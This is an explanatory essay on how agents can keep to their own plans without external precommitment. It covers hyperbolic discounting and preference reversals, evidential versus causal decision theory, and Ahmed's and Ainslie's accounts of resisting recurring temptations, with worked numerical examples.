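# Consistent decision policies for AI agents without external precommitment

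## Why agents abandon their own plans

A consistent decision policy is a rule that an agent follows whenever it applies, even when the agent would rather make an exception. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have studied this kind of consistency mainly in people, as self-control, weakness of will and dynamic choice (the theory of choices spread out over time). An agent that foresees its own lapse can sometimes protect a plan by removing the later choice. A dieter, for example, might keep no cake in the house. Often the agent can't remove the choice, or would have to give up too much to do so. The plan then survives only if the agent follows it when it would rather not. Researchers have recently begun to study this consistency in artificial agents, using formal models and tests of language models.

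### A case of temptation

Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, describes a worker who likes to stream a television series during her afternoon coffee break. She can watch no episodes and have a dull break, watch one and still get her work done, or watch two and leave the work unfinished. Her ranking of these outcomes changes as the afternoon goes on:

- At t1, when the break starts: one episode, then none, then two.
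- At t2, when the first episode ends: two episodes, then one, then none.
- At t3, after a second episode: one episode, then none, then two.

The second episode is a smaller-sooner reward, which she can have at once. The finished work is a larger-later reward, which comes after a delay. She resists if she chooses the finished work and yields if she chooses the episode. She preferred the finished work in advance, but at t2, when the episode is near, she prefers the episode. This switch is called a preference reversal.

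The agent learns nothing new between t1 and t2, and she may have foreseen the switch all along. In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling includes this foresight in his definition of the problem, in which a person knows beforehand that she would decide differently if she could decide early and rule out any later change of mind. Many such decisions recur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who wants to save for a decent retirement but, as each chance to save approaches, prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence. Her choices leave her without savings in old age, though she never chooses that outcome.

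### How discounting reverses a preference

To discount a reward is to give it less weight the later it arrives. Under hyperbolic discounting, an agent values a reward of size A at delay D as

A / (1 + kD)

where k measures how steeply value falls with delay. Take k = 1 per day and a choice between 60 now and 100 tomorrow. The first is worth 60 and the second 100 / 2 = 50, so the agent takes the 60. Now move both rewards five days into the future. The 60 is worth 60 / 6 = 10 and the 100 is worth 100 / 7, or about 14.3, so the agent prefers to wait. The rewards and the one-day gap between them are the same in both choices.

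The preference reverses because the extra day reduces the larger reward's value more when the smaller reward is at hand. At that point, waiting a day doubles the denominator and halves the larger reward's value. When the smaller reward is still five days away, the same extra day raises the denominator only from 6 to 7.

An agent that discounts exponentially multiplies a reward's value by the same factor r for each day of delay, so a reward of A that is D days away is worth A × r^D. The 60 is then worth 60 × r^D and the 100, which arrives a day later, is worth 100 × r^(D+1). The ratio of the two values is 60 / (100r), which does not depend on D. The agent therefore prefers the 60 at every distance if r is below 0.6, and the 100 at every distance if r is above 0.6. The table compares the hyperbolic agent with an exponential agent whose r is one half, so that both make the same choice when the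 60 is available immediately.

| Days until the 60 is due | Hyperbolic: 60 | Hyperbolic: 100 | Exponential: 60 | Exponential: 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 14.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 30 | 33.3 | 30 | 25 |
| ½ | 40 | 40 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

The hyperbolic agent plans to wait for the larger reward, but switches to the smaller one half a day before the smaller one is due. The exponential agent is also impatient, but it prefers the smaller reward from the start, so it has no earlier plan to abandon.

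*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) proves the general result. It models a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and weights each future date by its distance from the present. Her best plan equalises weighted marginal utility across all dates, so she gains nothing by moving a little consumption from one date to another. When she plans again later, every remaining date is closer. The old plan is still the best one only if this shift has multiplied all the weights by the same number, and that happens for every shift only when the weights fall at a constant proportional rate. In this model, a person who is free to reconsider will therefore keep endorsing her first plan if and only if she discounts exponentially. The inconsistency comes from weights that depend on how far off a date is, not from preferences tied to the calendar. Someone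 who values champagne more on her birthday can keep to a plan about it for months, because the birthday does not move.

The Stanford entry cites experiments suggesting that the discount curves of humans and other animals cross in many cases. Bermúdez gives a familiar example in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, a volume of essays that he edited. A person who will not wait until tomorrow to turn $10 into $11 will often wait from day 100 to day 101 for the same extra dollar. The exact shape of the curve is less certain. Pettigrew, reviewing the volume, reports that the psychologists Leonard Green and Joel Myerson found that a modified curve, the hyperboloid, fits the data better than the plain hyperbola. They also found that people discount large rewards less steeply than small ones, which can produce reversals even with exponential curves. Suppose an agent multiplies the 60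 by 0.5 for each day of delay and the 100 by 0.55. It prefers the 60 when that is immediate and the 100 is a day away (60 against 55), but it prefers the 100 when both are five days further off (about 2.8 against 1.9). So exponential discounting guarantees consistency only when the agent applies a single rate to all rewards, and a reversal by itself does not prove that the agent discounts hyperbolically.

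### Three ways through the decision tree

Bermúdez reduces the problem to a two-stage decision tree. When planning at t1, the agent can either precommit (a2), which guarantees the larger-later reward but reduces its value by δ, or leave its options open (a1). If it leaves them open, it chooses at t2 between the larger-later reward (a3) and the smaller-sooner one (a4), and by then its preference has reversed in favor of the smaller-sooner reward.

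| Chooser | At t1 | At t2 | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | a1 | a4 | The smaller-sooner reward |
| Sophisticated | a2 | No choice left | The larger-later reward minus δ |
| Resolute | a1 | a3 | The larger-later reward |

A myopic chooser acts on its current preferences and ignores its earlier ones. Strotz used the term "spendthrift" for a person who does this without noticing the pattern. She makes a best plan for her spending, follows the first part of it, then reconsiders and does the same with a new plan, so she never completes any of them.

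A sophisticated chooser reasons backwards from t2, predicting its later choices and taking them as given when it picks its current act. In the numerical example, the agent at t1 is five days from the smaller reward and foresees that it will take the 60 if it can. It therefore prefers to precommit whenever (100 − δ) / 7 exceeds 10, where δ is the amount it gives up to do so. The agent would sacrifice any amount less than 30 of the 100 to be sure of the rest.

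When no precommitment device is available, the sophisticated chooser falls back on what Strotz called consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those she will actually follow. The worker on her coffee break predicts that one episode will lead to two, and she prefers none to two, so she watches nothing. Thoma points out that she prefers one episode to none at every point in the afternoon, including the moment of temptation. Watching nothing amounts to a precommitment against the second episode, but it requires her to give up the first, which she could have kept if she had been able to stop after one.

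This reasoning assumes that the agent is certain to lapse. Martin Peterson and Peter Vallentyne, whose contribution to the volume is discussed by Pettigrew, object that people know they sometimes resist and so should not be sure of yielding. They still have the agent predict its later choices, but allow the prediction to be uncertain. If the agent in the example gives probability p to resisting at t2, leaving the options open is better than precommitting whenever δ is greater than 30 × (1 − p). When δ is 15, an agent that thinks itself more likely than not to resist should decline the device. The choice therefore depends heavily on p, and on whether the agent has any sound way of estimating it.

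A resolute chooser carries out its earlier plan even though its present preferences favour departing from it, and so gets the larger reward without giving anything up to secure it. This is hard to defend because of an assumption that Bermúdez finds in standard decision theory, the separability of preferences over time. Under this assumption, a rational agent considers only the values it assigns at the moment of choice, t2. The high value it once gave to the larger-later reward doesn't count unless the agent still values the reward that highly at t2.

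### What counts as external precommitment

External precommitment is an arrangement made in advance that removes or penalizes a later choice. Strotz opened his paper with the passage from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus tells his crew to bind him before the ship passes the Sirens, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz also gave everyday examples. People joined Christmas savings clubs that paid poor interest, and he took his own salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, although he could have earned interest on the difference. According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, the economist Alfred Marshall had already noticed poor households buying coal and alcohol in small amounts at retail prices rather than keeping a cheaper stock at home, but Strotz was the first theorist to trace the need for such measures to the shape of the discount function.

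Some commitment devices remove an option, while others only discourage it. Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, mentions people who have their jaws wired shut and smokers who carry no cigarettes, so they must ask others for them. A payroll scheme that moves part of each salary into a retirement fund, penalizes withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave does some of both.

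Strotz was puzzled that people do not bind themselves more often, and he explained it by uncertainty. A person who does not know what she will want next year, or what opportunities she will have, may give something up to keep her options open, and precommitment closes them. Precommitment also requires someone else to offer the contract, hold the money or physically restrain her. An agent therefore has good reason to want a method that works without external precommitment.

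An agent without external precommitment cannot use contracts, penalties, locked options or outside enforcers. This rules out a promise to a friend, which works by attaching a penalty to breaking it. It also rules out the worker's decision to skip the first episode, which involves no one else but removes the later choice. The agent can still use whatever it carries with it to the moment of choice: its memory of what it decided and did before, its beliefs (including beliefs about how it will behave), its character, and its procedure for reaching decisions. It may make a private resolution, provided that only the agent itself enforces it.

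### Acts, policies and two theories of choice

An act is what an agent does at a single point of choice, while a policy assigns an action to every situation the agent may meet. Turning off the screen today is an act, and "Stop after one episode, every afternoon" is a policy. At t1 the worker can rank that policy above all others, yet at each t2 she can still rank watching another episode above stopping. Whether she has a reason to stop depends partly on what she may count in favour of an act, and two theories of rational choice disagree about what she may count.

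Evidential decision theory (EDT) directs an agent to choose the act that would be the best news. Armendt gives the formula of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which sums over the possible consequences C of an act A:

V(A) = Σ P(C | A) × V(A & C)

The weight P(C | A) is the probability of the consequence conditional on the act. It goes up if the act is a sign of the consequence, whether or not the act causes it.

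Causal decision theory (CDT) directs an agent to choose the act whose effects it expects to be best. One standard version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional:

U(A) = Σ P(if A were done, S would obtain) × U(A & S)

Here S ranges over possible states of the world. The Alignment Forum explainer *Causal decision theories* turns this into a procedure, which is to imagine the world as it will be at the moment of action, change only the physical act, and run the laws of physics forward from there.

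The two formulas agree in most decisions, because an act is usually evidence of the outcomes it causes. Studying, for example, is evidence that a student will pass because it helps her pass. The formulas disagree in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted the agent would take both.

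| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time whichever way the agent chooses, and that utility equals money. Taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 by the evidential formula, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. One box is therefore better under EDT, as it would be for any accuracy above 50.05 per cent. The causal formula uses the same probability q that the million is in the box for both acts, because the agent's choice cannot change a past prediction. Taking one box is then worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

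Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that each one-boxer would have left with another $1,000 by taking both boxes. The dispute is unresolved. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment holds that Newcomb cases support CDT but that other examples, from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, support EDT. He concludes that a new account is needed to get all of them right.

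The same problem can arise without a predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two isolated players who think exactly alike and must each decide whether to cooperate. One player's cooperation is strong evidence that the other cooperates too, though it has no influence on the other's choice. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a more recent proposal, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run.

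### Plans that fail without a change of taste

Besides discounting, cyclic preferences can lead an agent to abandon a good plan, even if those preferences never change. The Stanford entry on dynamic choice describes a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn in which a man wears a device that passes electric current through his body. Each week he may raise the current by an imperceptible step in return for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back to a lower setting. He prefers each step to stopping where he is, yet the steps eventually lead to agony he would not accept for any amount of money.

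Forgetting can also lead an agent to depart from its policy. If the agent cannot remember whether it has already made a choice, the act that seems best given that uncertainty may differ from the one it would have planned beforehand.

The other source of abandoned plans is a situation in which someone predicts what the agent will do. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, an agent has reason to want to be a one-boxer, because the predictor fills the opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. After the prediction, an agent that follows CDT prefers to take both boxes, although it wants money just as much as before. Causal theorists can accept both preferences. They hold that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to act on it when the time comes.

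## When resisting now is evidence of resisting later

Newcomb's problem uses a predictor to separate EDT from CDT, but an ordinary temptation may also separate them if it recurs. Suppose the worker on her coffee break has just finished the first episode and knows that she will be in the same position every working afternoon. Whether she stops now or watches the second episode, she has some reason to expect that she will do the same tomorrow. In *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) expresses these expectations as two conditionals taken from the psychiatrist George Ainslie. One is "If I hold out now, I will hold out in the future", and the other connects giving in now with giving in later. Holton asks whether such conditionals could tell the agent what she is like, and whether the information would be accurate. How relevant the conditionals are to her decision depends on what makes them true.

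### Three links between one choice and the next

Resisting now may cause the agent to resist later. Each success might strengthen a habit, or the agent might remember the choice and treat it as a precedent. Alternatively, a lasting trait such as impulsiveness might produce both choices, in which case today's choice is evidence of tomorrow's without causing it. The agent might also make both choices by the same decision procedure, which gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.

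Two variants of the case help distinguish these links. In one, the agent forgets its choice as soon as it makes it. In the other, the agent must resist if a coin lands heads and yield if it lands tails.

| Link between the choices | The agent forgets its choice | A coin fixes its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cause: memory | Breaks | Weakens, if the agent knows about the coin |
| Cause: habit | Can survive | Can survive |
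| Shared trait | Survives | Breaks |
| Shared procedure | Survives | Breaks |

An agent cannot use a choice it has forgotten as a precedent. A habit can survive forgetting, since people keep many habits without remembering how they formed them. The causal link disappears completely only if the act leaves no trace. Forgetting also does not change the trait or the procedure, so at the moment of choice the act is as good a sign of them as it would be if the agent were going to remember it.

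The coin has nearly the opposite effect. An agent that resists because the coin landed heads has still gone without the smaller reward, and may find that easier next time. But the result of the toss does not depend on how impulsive the agent is or how it makes decisions, so it is no evidence of either.

Neither change distinguishes a shared trait from a shared procedure. To separate them, suppose the agent remains as impulsive as before but adopts a new way of making decisions overnight. Today's choice can still be evidence of tomorrow's through the trait, but no longer through the procedure. If the agent instead keeps its procedure and already knows exactly how impulsive it is, today's choice gives it no new information about the trait but can still be evidence through the procedure.

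Under CDT, an agent can count only the causal link between resisting now and resisting later. Under EDT, it can count all three links, because each can make later resistance more probable given that the agent resists now. The two theories therefore agree about an agent whose choices are connected only by habit. They differ most about an agent that keeps no trace of its choice, because today's choice then has no bearing on later ones under CDT but may have as much bearing as before under EDT.

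### An argument from recurring choices

Ahmed (2018), in *Self-Control and Hyperbolic Discounting*, uses this difference to argue that an agent may have reason to resist even if resisting has no effect on its later conduct. The chapter appears in the volume that Bermúdez edited. The argument, which Pettigrew summarises in his review of Bermúdez, has these steps:

1. The choice recurs, and the agent knows that it does.
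2. On each occasion, the agent prefers to yield this time and to resist on all later occasions.
3. Resisting now is evidence that the agent will resist later, whether or not it helps to bring that about.
4. This evidence is strong enough, and later resistance valuable enough, to outweigh what the agent would gain by yielding now.
5. The agent should choose the act that would be the best news, as EDT directs.

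The agent should therefore resist, even though nothing outside it enforces its plan. Its preference for the immediate reward does not have to change. The worker would still rather watch the second episode today if she could do so without learning anything about what she does on other afternoons.

The second step follows from the preference reversal. When the 60 is at hand, the hyperbolic agent wants to take it, but it still wants to wait for the 100 in every later choice. This gives the agent an obvious excuse. Ainslie (2012) points out in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* that a person under temptation can propose to take the smaller reward this once and the larger one every time after. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin expected people to do this in their model of procrastination.

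The exponential agent whose r is one half prefers the 60 at every distance, so it does not want to resist later. Evidence that it would resist later would be bad news, so the argument gives it no reason to resist now. The argument therefore applies to agents whose preferences reverse, not to all impatient agents.

The third step is a claim about evidence. According to Pettigrew, Ahmed thinks it likely that resisting once is evidence of resisting again, but does not think it likely that resisting once will make later resistance probable enough to justify the sacrifice. The evidential link is plausible for most people, whose past conduct is a fair guide to their future conduct, but resisting once could also be evidence of yielding later. Someone who indulges herself one day may make up for it the next. If the worker tends to alternate like this, yielding today is evidence that she will resist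 tomorrow, and EDT gives her an additional reason to yield.

A causal theorist can accept the first four steps and still reject the conclusion. If resisting today doesn't change what the worker does on other afternoons, she may as well watch the second episode. She should resist only if the causal part of the link between resisting today and resisting later is strong enough by itself.

Pettigrew notes that one can argue in either direction. Someone who already accepts EDT can conclude that a rational agent will resist whenever the premises hold. Someone who is already sure that a rational agent resists can treat the case as support for EDT, because EDT can explain why resisting is rational and CDT apparently can't.

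Arguing from self-control to EDT is harder, because a causal theorist can respond in two ways. One is to deny that rationality requires the agent to resist. Chrisoula Andreou, another contributor to Bermúdez, describes a motivational system that leads a person to act on competing desires in turn, but also lets her act on one out of turn when an unusually good opportunity arises. She argues that such a system may be working properly when a person gives in. The other response is to accept that the worker should stop, but for a different reason. Thoma and Alfred Mele, for example, distinguish the preferences that move a person to act from her considered judgement about what is best. In their view, the worker judges throughout the afternoon that it is best to stop, so she ought to stop even if stopping is not evidence of anything.

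The argument from EDT to self-control avoids these difficulties, but it needs an independent case for EDT. It also supports resisting only when the fourth step is true, which depends on the quantities involved.

### How strong the signal must be

Let G be the gain from yielding now, and let W be the value of resisting rather than yielding in every later choice, both as the agent values them at the moment of choice. Let p be the probability that the agent resists on a later occasion given that it resists now, and let q be the probability that it resists on a later occasion given that it yields now. The signal strength, d, is p − q.

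If the agent resists now, it gives up G and can expect to obtain a proportion p of W. If it yields now, it keeps G and can expect a proportion q of W. Resisting is better under EDT when

p × W > G + q × W

which is the same as

d > G / W

This form of the condition assumes that resisting now is equally good evidence about every later choice. If the evidence is weaker for more distant choices, the agent has to multiply the value of each later choice by the strength of the evidence about that choice before adding the values up.

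As an illustration, take the choice between 60 at once and 100 a day later, with k = 1, and suppose that it comes round every five days. The gain from yielding now is 60 − 50 = 10. The smaller reward in the nth later choice is 5n days away and the larger one 5n + 1 days away, so resisting in that choice is now worth

100 / (5n + 2) − 60 / (5n + 1)

For the next choice this is about 4.3, for the one after it about 2.9, and for the tenth about 0.7. The ten total about 17.1, and dividing 10 by 17.1 gives a threshold of about 0.585. An agent that expects to resist 80 per cent of the time if it resists now, and 20 per cent of the time if it yields, has a signal strength of 0.6 and should resist. If the figures are 70 and 20 per cent, the signal strength is 0.5 and the agent should yield.

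The threshold applies to the difference d between the two probabilities, so an agent that is very confident in its self-control may have less reason to resist than one that is less confident. If an agent expects to resist half the time even after yielding, d is at most 0.5, which is too small to meet the threshold with ten later choices.

A longer series lowers the threshold, though slowly:

| Later choices | Period covered | Value of resisting in all of them | d must exceed |
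|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 days | 9.3 | 1.08 (impossible) |
| 4 | 20 days | 11.0 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 50 days | 17.1 | 0.585 |
| 73 | 1 year | 32.2 | 0.31 |
| 3,650 | 50 years | 63.4 | 0.16 |

If three or fewer choices remain after this one, the agent should yield, even if resisting now would guarantee that it resists in all of them. The total value of the later choices grows without limit as the series gets longer, because the value of the nth later choice is roughly proportional to 1/n.

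Differences between agents could produce a signal of the required strength. Suppose that half of all agents are steady and resist 90 per cent of the time, while the rest are impulsive and resist 10 per cent of the time. If an agent with no idea which kind it is resists now, it should raise its probability of being steady from 0.5 to 0.9. It then expects to resist on any later occasion with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it yields, the same calculation gives 0.18. The signal strength is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, just enough for a series of ten. If the steady agents resist only 80 per cent of the time and the impulsive ones 20 per cent, the signal strength falls to 0.36, which is too weak for ten later choices but enough for a year of them.

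The value of the later choices also depends on how the agent discounts. Ainslie compares four rewards of 10, spaced ten units of time apart, for a hyperbolic and an exponential agent that both value the nearest one at 1. Together, the four rewards are worth 2.15 to the hyperbolic agent and 1.11 to the exponential agent. With ten such rewards, the hyperbolic total rises to 3.08, while the exponential total stays at about 1.11. Hyperbolic curves are steep at short delays but shallow at long ones, so distant rewards keep enough value to add noticeably to the total.

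Ainslie argues against an alternative called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which the economist David Laibson proposed. A quasi-hyperbolic agent multiplies the value of every delayed reward by a constant β, and again by δ for each unit of delay. Its preferences can also reverse, so the second step of the argument can apply to it. If β is 0.63 and δ is 0.794 per day, the agent values 100 tomorrow at about 50, so yielding gains it 10, as before. But resisting in all later choices, however many there are, is worth only about 5.6 to it now, so even certain evidence that it would resist later could not justify resisting now. If δ is 0.99 and β about 0.505, yielding still gains it 10, but resisting in the next choice alone is worth about 18.7. The evidential argument can therefore work without hyperbolic curves, provided that the agent gives enough weight to distant rewards. Ainslie accepts that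 a quasi-hyperbolic agent with this much patience could treat its present choice as a test case. He objects that people are born impatient, so a theory of self-control has to explain how they become patient.

Adding up the later choices is reasonable only if each act of resistance brings its own benefit. In *Guard against temptation*, Gold (2021) prefers to compare many temptations, such as skipping study for an exam that requires a certain number of evenings of work, to a project that succeeds only if enough people contribute. The agent should then compare G, the gain from yielding, with the value of the goal multiplied by how much resisting now, taken as evidence, raises the probability of reaching it. If the goal is now worth 50 and G is 10, resisting has to raise that probability by more than 0.2. One evening of study may be poor evidence of success when the agent still needs many more,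 but much better evidence when it needs only a few.

### The charge of managing the news

Causal theorists object that an agent that reasons like this is only managing the news. It gives up a real reward for favourable evidence about itself, but the sacrifice does not change the facts. The objection is easiest to see if the agent either resists in all ten later choices or yields in all ten. The table gives the total present value of the rewards in each case, including those from the present choice.

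| | Resists in all ten later choices | Yields in all ten later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Resists now | 99.0 | 81.9 |
| Yields now | 109.0 | 91.9 |

Yielding now is worth 10 more in both columns, just as taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in both columns of Newcomb's problem, so the two cases have the same structure. Ainslie (2007) uses Newcomb's problem as one of four thought experiments to challenge common assumptions about the will. Temptation also resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Gold notes that several writers have modelled temptation as a prisoner's dilemma between time-slices, meaning the agent at separate moments.

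Evidentialists (defenders of EDT) accept that the lower row is better in each column, but they argue that the probabilities the agent assigns to the columns should depend on which row it picks. In the example of steady and impulsive agents, resisting now has an expected value of 95.9 and yielding now has 95.0. If the connection between the present and later choices were perfect, the values would be 99.0 for resisting and 91.9 for yielding.

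Causal theorists may object that this reasoning would justify absurd behaviour elsewhere. People who go to a doctor in a given week are more likely than others to be ill that week, so an agent that wanted good news might stay at home, even though the visit would help if it were ill and do no harm if it were well. But EDT does not recommend this to a patient who already feels dizzy, because once she takes her symptoms into account, staying at home does not make it any more likely that she is healthy. EDT uses probabilities that take into account everything the agent knows, so a correlation in the general population isn't enough to justify staying at home.

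This reply also limits the evidential argument for self-control. The relevant signal strength is how much resisting now should raise an agent's expectation of resisting later, given what it already knows about its history and how tempted it feels, rather than the correlation between one day's conduct and the next among people in general. The figure must also hold for an agent that resists partly to gain that evidence. Holton's question about accuracy matters here. If someone resists today only because she wants to think well of her future conduct, and that motive will be gone tomorrow, her resistance is a poor sign of what she will do. But the signal may be as strong as before if the same consideration will move her every time.

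Evidentialists can also argue that temptation differs from the usual examples of managing the news, which involve facts such as a patient's illness or the contents of a box. The worker's later afternoons consist of her own choices, and she will make them when the same reasons apply. If she finds the evidential argument convincing today, she has some reason to expect that she will find it convincing tomorrow. A causal theorist will reply that tomorrow's choice is still separate, and that she can make it well or badly after yielding today. That is true, but in the example she is more likely to choose badly tomorrow if she yields today. The two sides disagree about whether this probability should count when she has no causal influence on it.

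The sacrifices also differ. Someone who leaves the transparent box behind loses $1,000 by any standard she has ever held. An agent that resists loses 10, but only by its valuation at the moment of temptation. Five days earlier, it valued resisting about 4.3 more than yielding. This difference makes resisting seem more reasonable than taking one box, but it doesn't especially support EDT. If the agent's earlier valuation counts, it is a reason to resist whether or not today's choice is evidence of anything. If only the present valuation counts, the earlier one is irrelevant under both theories.

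The news-management objection is therefore about as strong against resisting temptation as against taking one box. It does not identify a separate mistake in the argument about self-control, and someone who rejects it in Newcomb's problem has no reason to accept it here.

### When the agent knows which choice is the last

In Gold's example, a person would like just one biscuit with her coffee, but after each biscuit she wants another, and she makes essentially the same choice repeatedly until the packet is empty. When only one biscuit is left, she has no later choices to learn about, so resisting has no evidential benefit. If the packet is the whole series, she should eat the last biscuit under both EDT and CDT.

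This conclusion may also undermine the case for resisting at earlier choices. Suppose the agent is certain that it will yield at the last choice. Its act at the second-to-last choice then can't be evidence about what it will do next, because it already knows. The signal strength is zero, so it should yield there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier choice, back to the first. This reasoning is called backward induction.

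In the illustration with 60 and 100, the agent has reason to yield in each of the last four choices even without induction, because no possible signal meets the threshold when three or fewer choices remain afterward. Suppose an agent is certain that it will follow EDT throughout and knows that the series consists of the present choice and ten more. It would conclude that it will yield in the last four, so resisting in the choice before those would give it no evidence of resisting later, and it would yield there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier choice, so the agent would yield immediately. The threshold of 0.585 is therefore relevant only to an agent that is less certain about its later choices.

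Evidentialists can reply that the agent should not be certain it will yield, as Peterson and Vallentyne did in response to sophisticated choice. In the example of steady and impulsive agents, a steady agent's temperament makes it resist 90 per cent of the time. If its temperament works the same way at the end of the series, it will resist 90 per cent of the time there too. The induction fails at its first step because the agent does not know what it will do at the last choice, and what it does now is evidence about that.

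This defence requires the agent to believe that temperament will influence its later choices, even though it makes the present one by comparing expected values. If it will make the later choices the same way, temperament has to affect the comparison somehow, perhaps by changing how much the agent values each reward. Otherwise, the agent needs some explanation of why the present choice is different. An agent that knows it follows a decision theory perfectly may not have the uncertainty that this defence depends on.

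Another reply is that many temptations have no known last occasion. Suppose the series has a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each choice, and the agent's valuations are otherwise as before. The agent expects nine more choices on average, and resisting in all of them is now worth about 13.2. The threshold rises to about 0.76, which a sufficiently strong signal can still exceed. Because the agent never knows that a choice is the last, it has no certain endpoint from which to reason backwards, and it faces the same prospects each time.

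Real agents usually fall between these cases. The worker does not know when she will have her last coffee break, but she can be sure she won't have 100,000 of them. In principle, that upper limit is enough to restart the induction, since she could reason back from the hundred-thousandth break even though she almost certainly won't reach it. But she would have to be certain that at every break up to the limit she would yield and would expect to yield later. A doubt at any stage can interrupt the reasoning, so the open-ended case still depends partly on the agent's uncertainty about itself.

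Where a series ends may also depend on how the agent groups its choices. A person who reaches the last biscuit in today's packet will want biscuits again. If stopping before the end of this packet is evidence that she will stop before the end of the next one, her choice about the last biscuit is still linked to later choices.

### A temptation that never recurs

Regrouping helps less when the temptation is a single event. Ainslie mentions people who buy a house against their better judgement, or take an unskilled job instead of going to college. A person may face such a decision only once. W is then zero because there are no later choices of the same kind, so the present gain makes yielding the better choice under both EDT and CDT.

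An evidentialist can reply that the temptation belongs to a wider class. Someone who turns down the house shows some ability to stick to her better judgement, and may be more likely to keep to a budget or finish a course. More is at stake across the wider class, but the evidence is weaker because the situations have less in common. If the signal strength were only 0.1 and yielding gained 10, the later choices would have to be worth more than 100. With the 60 and 100 repeated every five days, that would take about 355,000 choices, or nearly five thousand years. A weak signal could be enough within a lifetime only if some later temptations involved much larger rewards than the present one.

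The other reply is to accept the result. EDT was never supposed to recommend resisting in every case, and an agent that gains something now and learns nothing about its later conduct may have no reason to resist. This reply is consistent, but it weakens the argument from self-control to EDT. Many people would say that the house buyer ought to keep to her earlier judgement, and that the worker on the last coffee break before she retires ought to do the same. If they are right, the reason cannot be that resisting is evidence of later resistance. It would have to be something present even when the temptation occurs only once, such as a plan made beforehand or the person's own view of which outcome is better.

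## Personal rules and the present choice as a precedent

The evidential argument depends on how strongly one choice predicts the next, and Ainslie's theory of willpower offers an explanation of why that link might be strong. In his view, people resist recurring temptations by adopting personal rules, under which each choice counts as a test case for a class of choices. A person who breaks her rule once has less reason to expect she will keep it later, and this loss of confidence affects what she does next.

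### How a choice becomes a test case

Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, bases the theory on two conditions. The present values of a series of expected rewards must roughly add up, as they did in the calculation for the 60 and the 100. The person's expectation of getting the whole series must also be able to depend on what she chooses now, even though nothing physically commits her. If both conditions hold, a personal rule works like this:

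1. The person knows that the temptation will return, but not how she will respond to it.
2. Her best evidence is what she has done in similar situations, and her present choice will add to that evidence.
3. If she resists, she can go on expecting the later rewards. If she yields, she loses much of that expectation.
4. Her present choice therefore puts the expected value of the whole series at stake.
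5. She resists if this stake is worth more to her than the immediate gain.

A dieter who eats one piece of chocolate gains no detectable weight, but according to Ainslie, she loses the expectation that she will stick to her diet. He calls this process recursive self-prediction because her forecast of her own choices feeds back into those choices.

The present choice matters most to someone with a mixed record. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) quotes a passage from Ainslie's 1992 book, in which he writes that a person who has given in often enough to know that self-control will be a problem, but not so often that she has lost hope, is likely to find that her current choice swings her expectations one way or the other.

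Ainslie also describes the process as intertemporal bargaining between a person's successive motivational states. These states share some goals, such as long-term sobriety, but not others, such as getting drunk tonight. Their situation resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player may cooperate because the other would retaliate against a defection. A person's later self has no motive to take revenge on her earlier self, but the threat of losing confidence in her future choices deters her much as retaliation would. If a recovering alcoholic takes a drink, she has less reason to expect that she will stay sober, and without that expectation she has little reason not to get drunk.

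Personal rules may make a hyperbolic discounter behave like an exponential one. Ainslie suggests that people who compete over money can learn to discount future sums at a constant rate. They can keep to this rule unless the rate is so low that their underlying preferences tempt them to break it often.

### Steady resistance and steady yielding

Because expectations and choices affect each other, two agents with the same preferences can end up behaving very differently. Suppose that every five days an agent chooses between 60 now and 100 a day later, always looking ten choices ahead. As before, it resists the 60 if the signal strength d is above 0.585.

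Let x be the probability that the agent currently gives to resisting on any later occasion. Suppose that resisting now closes a quarter of the gap between x and 1, and that yielding now cuts x to a quarter of its value. The signal strength is then

d = (0.25 + 0.75x) − 0.25x = 0.25 + 0.5x

so the agent resists if x is above about 0.67. The table follows two agents that start on either side of this level.

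| Choice | First agent: x | First agent: d | First agent's act | Second agent: x | Second agent: d | Second agent's act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Resists | 0.60 | 0.55 | Yields |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.64 | Resists | 0.15 | 0.33 | Yields |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.67 | Resists | 0.04 | 0.27 | Yields |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.69 | Resists | 0.01 | 0.25 | Yields |

The first agent becomes more confident each time it resists, and keeps resisting. The second soon hardly expects to resist, and keeps yielding. A more confident agent has more to lose here, because a lapse would destroy most of its confidence.

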